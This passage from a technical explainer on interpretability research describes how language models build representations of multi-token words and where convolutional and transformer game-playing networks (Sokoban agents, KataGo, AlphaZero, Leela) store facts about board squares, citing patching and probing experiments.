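Pieces of a word pose the same problem as "New" and "York", but researchers have studied them much more closely because many words can also be read as a single token, which gives a right answer to compare against. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that Llama 2-7B normally reads as one token into two pieces. They compared the vector at the second piece, near the end of the network, with the vector the model computes for the whole word. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that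 point the same way, was 0.91 for "po|or" but only 0.48 for "err|or".

"Poor" and "error" share their second piece, "or", so any difference between them at that piece must have come from the first piece through attention. The researchers took the output of the attention heads at "or" in layer 1, the network's second layer, from the "poor" run and patched it into the "error" run. Across 6,409 such pairs, the patch moved the final vector 53% of the way to matching the other word's, more than patching any other single component did. The same kind of patch had about an eighth of the effect for ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat".

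Pairs that share their first piece, such as "fo|lder" and "fo|od", gave the opposite result. Patching the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP output in the same layer closed 53%. Attention moves the identity of the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second, as in the "New York" example. This split between attention and the MLP appeared in all twelve models tested.

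Two details differ from the example. The signal from attention is weak, with a cosine similarity of only 0.053 between what the three main heads write and the vector for the whole word, so it contributes to the word's representation but is not a copy of the word. The MLP also seems to respond gradually. When the researchers scaled its output from zero to its normal size, the match with the whole word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They conclude that the MLP does not act as a gate that retrieves a stored word. However, they scaled the output after the MLP's nonlinear function, so single units inside could still have thresholds.

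In a word such as "part|ic|ipa|tion", the first token passes information to the last both directly and through the tokens between them. Busigin and Pinter disturbed one middle position at a time in five-token words. Each position mattered in only two or three layers, and these came about one layer later for each step along the word. Disturbing all the middle positions at once lowered the match by at most 21%, so the direct route probably carries most of the signal. Two-token words were largely complete by layer 2, and six-token words by layer 6.

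The experiment covers only words that the model also has as single tokens. To test names and rare words that always take several tokens, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took the vector at a word's last token and inserted it into the prompt "Repeat this word twice", in place of the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama 2-7B wrote out the full word in up to 64% of cases. For about 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model may never form a vector for those words, or it may form one that does not work as an input.

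Kaplan and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell real words from shuffled pieces of words. It was 89% accurate on a word's last token but only 61% accurate on the same word's second-to-last token, where guessing would give 50%.

### What happens to the pieces

Once the vector at "York" represents the city, the model may no longer need the separate tokens. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found signs that it discards them. They trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token, the next token, or one of the three before it. At most tokens, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens after the early layers. Accuracy for both dropped sharply at the last token of a name like "Star Wars" or of a word split into several tokens, such as "n|ort|he|astern".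 It did not drop this way at "Star", which is part of the name but not its end.

The researchers turned this into a way to find the units that a model treats as words. For a token at t and a neighbour i places away, they measured how much the probe's probability for the correct neighbour fell between layers 1 and 9:

δ(t, i) = P₁(token t+i) − P₉(token t+i)

A sequence scores highly if its tokens lose information about each other, and scores lower if they also lose information about tokens outside it. For example, "g|ary" scores badly because "g" also loses information about "Cal", the start of "Calgary". The method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b from 500 Wikipedia articles, and 45% of them were multi-token words or names. It missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the recovered sequences were multi-token words or names, though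 others were set phrases like "thank you for your understanding". The drop in probe accuracy is clear in both models, but it is an unreliable way to detect words.

"Erasure" may also be too strong a word. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, for almost all settings of the weights, different prompts lead to different vectors at the last token. It also gives a method that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at all positions, working from left to right and trying each token in the vocabulary until the vector matches. So in principle, the vector at "York" still differs depending on whether "New" or "old" came before. The difference could be too small for the model to use, because an exact match can rely on the last decimal place. The probes show only that one kind of linear readout stops working. They were trained on ordinary text, so they could also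 miss tokens that the model stores along different directions at the ends of names.

When searching for "New" at the position of "York", the layer therefore matters as much as the position. Before attention has acted, the vector at that position cannot contain "New". A few layers later, a probe may be able to read "New" from the vector. In later layers, the vector may contain the concept New York with no readable trace of "New".

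### Fetching a fact when it is needed

A transformer keeps the vectors of all earlier tokens available, so it generally doesn't need to copy a fact forward from token to token. Older recurrent networks pass one state along the text and lose whatever that state fails to carry forward. If a question about New York comes 500 tokens after the name, a head at the question can take the information directly from "York", even if the tokens in between contain nothing about the city.

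Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that fetch whole words in this way. Their prompts contained a sequence of random tokens twice, with a name of several tokens after the first occurrence. They looked for heads that raised the probability of the name's second token just before the name was due again. A head that copies one token at a time would raise only the probability of the first. The heads they found tend to attend to the last token of the earlier name, which should hold the complete word. For example, when Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "window|p|ane", these heads attend to "ane", while the heads that copy single tokens attend to "window".

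The researchers disabled each group of heads in turn to see what it does. Without the whole-word heads, Llama-2-7b got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy nonsense. Without the single-token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased sentences it was asked to copy. Llama-3-8b, also without its single-token heads, replaced a loop in a Python program it was copying with a shorter expression that had the same effect. Evidently, the meaning was still available at the ends of the earlier words, and the whole-word heads retrieved it as the model produced the copy.

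Luger and colleagues describe a related head in Claude Haiku 3.5. In multiple-choice questions, it attends from the position where the model must answer to the option the model has marked as correct, and copies that option's label. In dialogues and classification tasks, it seems to do the same for whatever the model is about to mention. The head's query matches the mark, and the head then copies the content stored at the marked position.

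Leaving facts where they are also saves space in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that a single MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has channels, so demand for space is high. Copying every fact to every later position would use up much of that space.

However, a head can fetch a fact only if a lower layer has already computed it, and the reading position needs enough layers afterwards to use it. Some models restrict attention to a window of recent tokens, so facts from outside the window can arrive only through intermediate positions. Models do copy some facts forward, such as the Zambian feature at "a" or the sentiment of a clause at its comma. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model copies a given fact forward or fetches it later. If the model fetches it later, we would expect a probe at the tokens in between to fail.

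### Features that use several heads

So far, one head or a few have carried out each move, but in trained models more heads often share the work. In Busigin and Pinter's experiment, one head of layer 1 closed 17% of the gap on its own and two others closed 7% between them, but all three together closed 39%. If three heads each put a weight of 0.3 on the previous token and write "New" along the same direction, the total at "York" is 0.9. That is almost as much as in the worked example, though none of the three would look like a previous-token head.

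Attention superposition is the idea that a model spreads its attention features over several heads, and that each head takes part in many of them. In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team published preliminary evidence for it. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, trained what they call multi-token transcoders. A multi-token transcoder is a network that imitates one layer of a transformer but takes in the vectors of a whole text at once. Each of its features i works in four steps:

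1. An encoder measures how strongly the feature is present at each source position s, as in an SAE. Call this f_i[s].
2. The feature has its own attention pattern, a fixed mixture of the patterns of the original heads: A_i[t, s] = c_i1 A_1[t, s] + c_i2 A_2[t, s] + … The mixture can also include a term that leaves information where it is.
3. The pattern moves the feature: g_i[t] = A_i[t, 1] f_i[1] + … + A_i[t, t] f_i[t].
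4. At position t the transcoder adds g_i[t] times a fixed output direction.

An SAE entry shows only that a feature is active at position t. A transcoder feature also shows what information moved and which position it came from. Someone who looks only at the position "a" can't learn either from the Zambian feature there.

The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature picked out surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Other features had a positive weight on the current token and a negative weight on the previous one, which may let them detect a change from one token to the next.

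To test for superposition, Jermyn and colleagues also trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. It needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and more of its features linked seemingly unrelated tokens. They treat this as moderate evidence for superposition. Superposition may also extend across layers, since an SAE trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs.

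The equations separate where a head attends from what it copies, but Jermyn and colleagues asked whether the two are linked in practice. Features trained to capture both at once described the layer somewhat better than ordinary SAE features that the researchers passed through the heads afterwards. They take this as a sign of a link, but their comparisons were rough, and one restricted the SAE features to a single head.

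Multi-token transcoders take the original attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why a head looks where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, approach that question by splitting the score. If the vector at t is roughly a sum of feature directions d_i with strengths a_i, and the vector at s a sum of directions e_j with strengths b_j, then

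score[t, s] ≈ sum over i and j of a_i b_j (d_i · W_Qᵀ W_K e_j) / √d

Each term belongs to one feature at the query position and one at the key position, and the largest terms explain the weight. Luger and colleagues found the rhyme and the Zambian feature this way. The method explains single cases better than it predicts new ones. For the head that links the two tokens of a year, the terms paired the token "1" with the three digits after it, which suggested that the head would work for every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tried each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

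## How does convolution move information between grid squares?

Convolution brings information from other squares of a grid to the current one, roughly as attention does between positions in a text. It applies the same weights to the same-shaped block of neighbours around every square, whatever is on the board, whereas attention uses queries and keys to choose its sources.

### The equations for one block

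A 3×3 convolution has nine weight matrices, one for each offset from the current square. Leaving out a constant bias,

conv(x)[i, j] = sum over a and b from −1 to 1 of W[a, b] x[i+a, j+b]

Here i is the row offset and j the column offset, so W[0, 0] applies to the square itself and W[0, −1] to its left neighbour. If W[0, −1] copies a channel and the other eight matrices have zero weights for it, the layer shifts that channel one square to the right, much as a previous-token head moves information one token forward in a text. With 256 channels, the nine matrices hold about 590,000 weights, and the layer uses the same weights at every square.

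A residual block usually contains two such layers. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes the blocks of KataGo, an open-source Go program:

u = conv₁(ReLU(norm(h[l])))

h[l+1] = h[l] + conv₂(ReLU(norm(u)))

The norm step rescales each channel. In this design the nonlinear functions apply only to the copy that enters the convolutions, so the stream is a running sum, as in a transformer. The second convolution uses u at the neighbouring squares, and u at each of those squares already depends on that square's neighbours, so one block can move information two squares.

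### How many layers a board needs

The receptive field of an activation is the region of the input that can influence it. A k×k layer that computes an output at every square reaches (k − 1)/2 squares in each direction, so it adds k − 1 to the width of the field. After L layers,

width = 1 + L(k − 1)

With 3×3 kernels, the receptive field after L layers is 1 + 2L squares wide, extending L squares in every direction, including diagonally. Opposite corners of a chessboard are seven diagonal steps apart, so one can affect the other only after seven layers. On a 19×19 Go board, this takes 18 layers. The fields are then 15 and 37 squares wide, nearly twice the width of the board, because most of a corner square's field lies off the board. Four layers give a field wider than a chessboard, but only the four squares in the centre can then receive information from the whole board.

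KataGo begins with a 5×5 layer, which reaches two squares, so eight blocks after it can connect opposite corners. Wu started training with a network of only six blocks, which reaches 14 squares. By convolution alone, the vector at one corner of that network could not contain any information about the opposite corner. A probe for this information would fail because of the network's limited reach, regardless of training.

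Networks for photographs usually widen the field by shrinking the grid. A layer with stride 2 computes an output only at every second square, so each step in a later layer covers twice the distance in the input. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025) gives the general formula:

width = 1 + sum over layers of (k − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

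Four 3×3 layers have a receptive field 9 squares wide, or 15 if the first layer has stride 2. For a network that reconstructs medical images, *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025) reports receptive fields of 49, 143, 331 and more than 640 pixels at depth settings of one, two, three and four.

### Why distant squares usually count for less

The formula gives the squares that can influence an activation, but most of them have little influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) measures influence by the derivative, meaning how much the output changes when one input pixel changes slightly. The paper calls the region with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field.

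It is smaller because information has many more ways to stay near its starting point than to travel far. At each 3×3 layer it can move to any of eight neighbours or stay put. Over seven layers, away from the edges, 154,449 paths lead from a square back to itself, but only one leads to the square seven steps away on the diagonal. If all weights are equal and there are no nonlinear functions, influence is proportional to the number of paths. Luo and colleagues show that it then approaches a bell curve with standard deviation

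σ = √(L(k² − 1)/12)

With 3×3 kernels, σ is 2.2 squares after seven layers and 3.5 after 18. The theoretical field grows in proportion to L, but the effective field grows only in proportion to √L, so doubling the effective field takes four times as many layers. Larger kernels widen the effective field more than extra layers do. A single 11×11 layer has the same σ as fifteen 3×3 layers, and *UniConvNet* (2025) combines kernels from 7×7 to 11×11 for this purpose. Skip connections narrow the effective field, because information that bypasses a block stays on the same square.

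Luo and colleagues also trained a ResNet with 17 blocks on photographs 32 pixels wide. Its theoretical field was 74 pixels wide, but its effective field did not fill the image. In a network that labels street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide, while the effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and 150 after.

As this growth during training illustrates, the bell curve describes an average over paths. A network that learns to shift one channel by a square in layer after layer, with a weight of 1 each time, can carry a feature across the whole board at full strength along a single path. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports kernels that extend a planned route one square at a time in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A small effective field therefore makes it less likely that a vector contains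 a fact about a distant square, but does not rule it out.

More recent measurements are consistent with this. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) compares several kinds of network and finds that the convolutional baselines stay local. *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) measured ResNet-50 on 5,000 photographs. The effective field grew from one stage to the next by about the same factor as the grid shrank, so it stayed roughly the same size when counted in squares of the current grid.

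### "A is left of B"

In a left-to-right language model, the pair "New York" can have its feature at "York" but not at "New". A grid imposes no such order. Suppose one channel marks squares that contain A and another marks squares that contain B. A unit that detects "A is directly left of B" could use any of these formulas, where [i, j] is the square at which it writes the result:

- At A's square: ReLU(A[i, j] + B[i, j+1] − 1)
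- At B's square: ReLU(A[i, j−1] + B[i, j] − 1)
- At the square above A: ReLU(A[i+1, j] + B[i+1, j+1] − 1)

Each fits in one 3×3 kernel, and away from the edges all three detect the same pairs. Six squares have both A and B in their 3×3 neighbourhood, and after a second layer, 20 squares have both in their receptive field.

The architecture doesn't favour any one of these squares, because if a layer writes the feature one square too high, the next can read it with W[−1, 0] instead of W[0, 0] and produce the same output. Only the network's input and output tie information to particular squares. In KataGo's input, each stone is at its own square. At the output, the part that scores moves uses only 1×1 convolutions and whole-board pooling, so anything specific to a move must be at that move's square by the end of the last block. An image classifier that averages over the entire grid at the end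 lacks this output constraint.

Convolution applies the same weights at every square, so a channel that stores the pair one square up in one part of the board does so in every other part, except perhaps near the edges. A researcher who finds this offset once can correct for it everywhere.

### A feature stored one square off

The following 4×4 board has black stones (B) and white stones (W). A researcher wants to know whether the network represents "a black stone with a white stone directly to its right", and puts the label at the black stone, but the network stores the feature at the white stone.

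| Row | Stones | Label | Value of the pair channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | · B W · | 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | · · · W | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | B W · B | 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 |
| 4 | · · B · | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |

Suppose the vector at each square has three channels: black stone, white stone and pair. All four black stones then have the vector (1, 0, 0), but two are labelled 1 and two are labelled 0. A 1×1 probe's only input is the vector at the square it classifies, so it cannot tell these stones apart, and neither could a more powerful classifier with the same input. This failure is easy to overlook because a probe that always predicts 0 is still right on 14 of the 16 squares, an accuracy of 87.5%.

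If the probe instead reads the vector one square to the right of the square being labelled, it can use the pair channel to label all 16 squares correctly (counting squares off the board as zeros). A 3×3 probe can do the same by putting its weight on the pair channel of the right-hand neighbour.

The 3×3 probe would succeed even without the pair channel, because it could add "black here" to "white on the right" and apply a threshold, as with "New York". Its success therefore shows only that the information is nearby. A shifted 1×1 probe gives stronger evidence because it reads only one vector and cannot combine two squares itself. Without the pair channel, it could not distinguish the white stone in row 2 from those in rows 1 and 3. Nine shifted probes, one per offset, cover the same neighbourhood as a 3×3 probe and also show where the feature is stored.

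### Fixed offsets and routing by content

*Unifying Convolution and Attention via Convolutional Nearest Neighbors* (Kang and Rocha Neto, 2025) treats convolution and attention as two versions of one operation, which selects neighbours and combines their vectors. Convolution selects neighbours by location, while attention selects them by similarity of content.

| | 3×3 convolution | Attention head in a language model |
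|---|---|---|
| Where information comes from | the same nine offsets every time | wherever a key matches the query |
| Distance in one layer | one square | any distance |
| Direction | all directions | from earlier positions to later ones |

A kernel has separate weights for left and right, but the matrices that produce queries, keys and values do not, as *Translution* (2025) points out. A transformer therefore needs an added position signal to distinguish left from right. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) proves that attention with relative position encoding can express any 3×3 convolution using nine heads, each attending to one of the nine offsets.

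Convolution needs many layers to imitate attention between distant squares, because it has to pass information through the squares in between. Suppose a chess rook on a1 attacks h1, at the other end of an empty row. A convolutional network can mark b1 as attacked in the first layer, c1 in the second and so on, stopping at any occupied square. It reaches h1 in the seventh layer. An attention head at h1 could find the rook in a single layer, though the model would still have to check for pieces in the way.

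In a transformer, the tokens between a name and a question about it may therefore carry no information about the name. In a purely convolutional network, however, information that crosses the board must be at some intermediate square in every intermediate layer. It may take an indirect route, or the network may encode it differently on the way, but a researcher who finds it at both ends should expect to find some trace of it at squares in between.

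The limits on probes also differ, depending on token order in a language model and on the distance between squares in a convolutional network. After enough layers, a square in a convolutional network can receive information from every direction.

The short reach of convolution seems to limit accuracy. When Kang and Rocha Neto gave ResNet-50 an extra branch that selects neighbours by similarity, its accuracy on ImageNet rose by 3.0%. This combination also did better than a version that replaced convolution altogether.

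### Global pooling

Go programs often need distant information for local decisions. In a ko, for example, a player may not recapture a stone immediately, so the player first makes a threat elsewhere that the opponent must answer. Whether the ko is worth fighting depends on the threats available across the whole board.

KataGo has a shortcut for this in two or three of its blocks. Wu splits the channels into a group G, which the network summarises over the whole board, and a group X, which receives the summary:

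g = (mean of G, mean of G × (board width − 14)/10, maximum of G)

X′[i, j] = X[i, j] + W g

The mean and maximum run over all squares, separately for each channel. The second entry lets the same weights work on boards of different sizes. Every square receives the same vector W g, so one layer can carry information from any square to all the others.

The summary does not include the location the fact came from. If a channel is 1 at one square of a 19×19 board and 0 elsewhere, its maximum is 1 and its mean is about 0.003, whichever square it is. After such a layer, a probe at the centre might detect that there is a ko somewhere on the board. A probe at any other square could detect this equally well, so success at the centre would not be evidence that the ko is there.

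To measure the benefit, Wu trained a version without this pooling for about two days. It reached a rating of 1153 Elo, compared with 1329 for the full program. With that gap, the stronger player wins about 73% of games. The version without pooling needed 1.6 times as much training to reach the same level. Pooling made little difference early in training and more later.

Pooling can also speed up communication in networks that run the same layers repeatedly. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies one such network, which adds pooled activations to its next step.

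### How zero padding reveals where a square is

A convolutional network uses the same weights at every square, but it can still represent where on the grid a square lies because the kernel's input differs at the edges. At a corner, five of the nine squares under a 3×3 kernel are off the board, and most networks fill them with zeros.

A single row of seven squares is enough to show the effect. Every square starts at 1, and each layer replaces it with the sum of itself and its two neighbours:

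| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| After layer 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| After layer 3 | 13 | 22 | 26 | 27 | 26 | 22 | 13 |

The input is the same at every square, but after three layers each value corresponds to one distance from the nearest edge. A kernel that copies only from the left would give the two ends different values. The influence of the edge moves inward one square per layer, so it reaches every square of a chessboard after four layers and every square of a 19×19 board after ten. The edge is particularly easy to detect in KataGo because one of its input channels is 1 at every square.

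Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, looked for position information in networks trained to classify photographs. They froze each network and trained a readout on its features, using a single 3×3 convolution without padding, to produce a map that rises steadily from left to right whatever the image contains. The rank correlation between the predicted and true maps was 0.742 for VGG16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152, where 1 would be perfect. It was 0.012 when the readout used the photographs directly.

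With VGG16, enlarging the readout from 1×1 to 7×7 also raised the score from 0.542 to 0.828. As in the example with the stones, the vectors at neighbouring squares held information that the 1×1 readout could not get from the square's own vector. The larger readout also had more weights to fit, which may explain part of the gain.

Removing the padding from VGG16 lowered the correlation from 0.742 to 0.381, though some of that drop may have come from disturbing a network that had trained with padding. The remaining 0.381 seems to conflict with a larger study. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) concludes that networks without padding cannot encode position. In a cleaner comparison, *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024) found that networks given a constant input could work out position only with zero padding.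 They failed with three other kinds of padding, all of which fill the border with values from the image and so leave no visible edge around a constant image.

The effect of padding reaches far into an image. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, placed small photographs at the top left or bottom right of a black square, added a black border and trained networks to tell the two locations apart. ResNet-18 could still do this with a border of 128 pixels, whereas no point in a standard 224 by 224 pixel image is more than 112 pixels from the nearest edge. A network with a receptive field of 33 pixels failed once the edge was far away. *Don't Think It Twice* (2024) found that, in a network for pulse signals, padding affected more than half of the activations after the fifth layer.

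Kayhan and van Gemert also tested a version of "A is left of B". A network had to decide whether a red block was to the left of a green one. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were near the top and pairs with green on the left were near the bottom. The network scored 99.8% on new images with the same arrangement, but only 8.4% when the researchers swapped top and bottom, because it had mostly learned the blocks' vertical position instead of their left-right order. With padding that wraps around from the opposite side of the image, which removes the edge, it scored 73.7% on both tests.

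A probe can use the same shortcut. Sky is usually near the top of a photograph, so a probe for "sky" at one patch may succeed because the patch's vector encodes its height in the image. A second probe that receives only each patch's row and column shows how much of the first probe's score could come from location alone.

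## Do networks that play board games store facts about a square at that square?

A convolutional network could store a fact about one square at a neighbouring square and play just as well, so only experiments can show where a trained network stores it. Board games are well suited to these experiments because the rules determine what is true of each square, and many of the networks have one vector per square at every layer.

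Researchers have looked most closely at Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and good play takes planning.

### A network that runs the same layers again

The Sokoban studies use a convolutional recurrent network called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It runs its three layers three times per move and carries activations over between these runs, called ticks, and between moves. A plain residual network runs each layer once per input and carries no activations over between inputs.

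The layers also update their vectors differently. Instead of adding to a residual stream, a ConvLSTM layer keeps a memory c, which it updates at each square and in each channel:

c_new = f · c_old + i · j

h = o · tanh(c_new)

The gates f, i, j and o come from convolutions over the board, the previous layer's output and the layer's own last output. If f were always 1, c would be a running sum like the residual stream. Taufeeque and colleagues found that this sum contributes little to their network's performance. When they replaced c with its average at the start of every move, performance fell by 21%. When they did the same to h, the network solved no levels at all.

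A DRC passes the information in its hidden state h to the next tick through 3×3 kernels, which can shift it by a square, and through a pooled summary of the whole board. A DRC therefore does less to keep information at its square than a residual stream does.

### Reading a plan from single squares

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, hypothesised that the memory of a DRC lines up with the board, so that facts about square (x, y) are at position (x, y). They looked for two facts about every square:

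- whether the agent will step onto the square later, and from which direction the next time
- whether the agent will push a box off the square later, and in which direction the next time

Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on walls, boxes and targets all over the board, even if the network stores it at a single square.

The memory has 32 channels, so a 1×1 probe with one weight per channel for each of the five values has 160 weights. A 3×3 probe, which also covers the eight neighbouring squares, has 1,440. For comparison, the researchers trained probes of both sizes on the raw board. Most squares have the value "never", so they scored the probes by macro F1, which counts all five values equally, however rare.

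Both probe sizes did far better on the memory than on the raw board. Enlarging the probe from 1×1 to 3×3 helped a great deal on the raw board and hardly at all on the memory. The gain on the raw board shows that neighbouring squares contain useful clues and that a 3×3 probe can use them. If the network had stored its plan one square over, like the pair feature in the example with black and white stones, the larger probe should have done better on the memory too. So most of what a linear probe can learn about a square is in that square's own vector. The neighbours may also hold this information, since a second copy would not improve the score.

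Bush and colleagues also edited the vectors at individual squares. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the vectors along the short route, and added the direction for turning onto the long route at the start of that route.

| Edit to the last layer | Levels solved by the long route | Same edit with random directions |
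|---|---|---|
| Reroute the agent | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Reroute a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the first layer, the box edits worked in 56.2% of levels, compared with 31.5% for random directions. These results show that the agent uses the vectors at roughly the expected squares. They can't rule out a shift of one square, because the next convolution spreads every edit to neighbouring squares.

### Most channels are one square off

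Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels of their own DRC, 32 in each layer, without using probes. They classified 59 as path channels: 20 for the boxes' routes, 10 for the agent's route and 29 that combine several directions. A "box right" channel, for instance, is strongly active at the squares from which a box will move right.

To check this classification, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous move, so that the network had to work it out again from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 path channels, picked at random to match the size of the other group, still lowered it by 41.3%. The experiment identifies which channels hold the plan but not where on the board they hold it, since it clears a channel at every square at once.

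In an appendix to the study, the researchers predicted each channel's activations from facts about the board and about future moves. They tried shifting those facts by up to two squares in each direction and kept the shift that fitted best. Only 25 of the 96 channels fitted best without a shift. The other 71 were offset, nearly all by one square up, left or both. Of the six channels for pushing a box down, two are on the correct square, two are one square to the left and two are one square up. The pictures in the paper correct for these shifts, so the channels look perfectly aligned with the board.

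One reason 1×1 probes did so well may be that Bush and colleagues studied a different DRC, which uses only 3×3 kernels. The DRC with the shifted channels begins with two 4×4 convolutions. A 4×4 kernel has no central square, so its output is off by half a square both vertically and horizontally, and two in a row can add up to a whole square. This would also explain why nearly all the shifts go the same way.

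Another reason is that a shifted path channel is often right by accident. Suppose the agent will push a box down one column from row 2 to row 5, and compare an aligned channel with one that is shifted up by a square:

| Row | Will the agent push a box down from here? | Aligned channel | Channel shifted one up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | yes | 1 | 0 |
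| 5 | no | 0 | 0 |

The shifted channel is wrong only at the two ends of the route, however long the route is. A channel shifted to the left would miss the entire column. A 1×1 probe can also give most weight to whichever of the six channels for the same direction happen to line up. A test of exact alignment should therefore focus on the ends and corners of routes.

A constant shift does not harm the network. Its kernels extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, which requires only that neighbouring squares stay neighbours. When a route hits a wall, a negative activation travels back along the route and cancels it. Researchers reading the weights do have to account for the shifts, so Taufeeque and colleagues centred each kernel by the difference between the shifts of the two channels it connects before comparing it with other kernels.

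Some plan steps involve more than one square. To push a box down, the agent must stand above it, and one kernel copies the "box down" channel into an "agent down" channel one square higher. The network then represents the same push at both the box's square and the agent's.

Conversely, the vector at one square can hold two facts. If one box will cross a square first and another will cross it later in a different direction, the network stores the later push in a separate long-term channel. Once the first push is over, the network moves the second to the short-term channel for its direction. A probe for the next push from that square would find only the first push.

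### One fact repeated at every square

Four channels, one per direction, extract the agent's next move from the plan and mark it at the agent's square. The network then takes the maximum of each channel over the whole board and writes the result to every square of four more channels, which Taufeeque and colleagues call pooled next-action channels. An MLP uses these pooled channels to choose the move.

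To test their labels, the researchers edited each group of channels in 10,000 game situations and counted how often the agent switched to the move they had chosen.

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next-action channels | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-route channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-route channels | 53.2% |
| Probe direction for box routes | 82.5% |
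| Probe direction for agent routes | 20.7% |

Agent-route channels score lower partly because the test included moves where the agent was pushing a box, and these channels affect the choice only when it isn't. The probe directions do worse than the channels because, according to the researchers, probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

A probe for "the agent's next move is up" should succeed at every square, as with the ko after global pooling in KataGo, so success at a box's square would not show that the network links the move to that box. Running the same probe at a few squares unrelated to the move should show that it succeeds there too.

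The MLP that follows takes input from every square, with separate weights for each, so it can use a fact wherever earlier layers stored it. Unlike KataGo, this network therefore has no output stage that forces facts back to their own squares, and the shifts can persist to the end.

### Plain convolutional residual networks

There is less evidence about squares for ordinary residual networks. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained linear probes for many human chess concepts at every block of its network and at many stages of training. The probes predicted many of the concepts better from the network's activations than from its input. The paper summarises the results in "what-when-where" plots, in which "where" means the depth of the block, not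 the square on the board.

The concepts McGrath and colleagues tested include material, mobility, king safety and whether there is a passed pawn (one that no enemy pawn can stop). Each concept has a single value for the whole board, even though a passed pawn stands on a particular square. A high score in some block therefore shows that the information is present by that depth, but not which of the 64 squares holds it. They also measured how single units vary with the pieces in the input, which comes closer to testing alignment.

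*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network that had learned to steer an agent to a piece of cheese, and identified 11 channels that seem to track the cheese. The researchers edited these channels to try to send the agent to a chosen square, and repeated this for every open square of the maze. They scored each attempt by the normalised probability that the agent would follow the path to that square. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

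One channel can send the agent to many different squares, so the destination presumably depends on where in the channel the activity is. The channel would then form a map of the maze. But moving the cheese worked better than either edit. The researchers infer that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they had not found, which may or may not follow the layout of the maze.

### Leela and the squares of future moves

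Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The version they used is a transformer with 15 layers and 64 positions, one per square. Attention can carry information between any two squares in either direction.

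Leela's output, unlike the DRC's, ties facts to squares. The network scores each possible move from only two of the final vectors, those at the piece's starting square and its target square. Information about the current move must therefore reach those squares by the last layer. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores information about later moves at those moves' squares.

The researchers used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The researchers made a small change to the board at h6, chosen because it strongly affected Leela's preferred move. They then patched Leela's activations from the changed board into the original, one square at a time. Patching had the largest effect at h6 in the early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the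 late layers.

The other puzzles followed the same pattern. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the 61 squares other than the changed square and the targets of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

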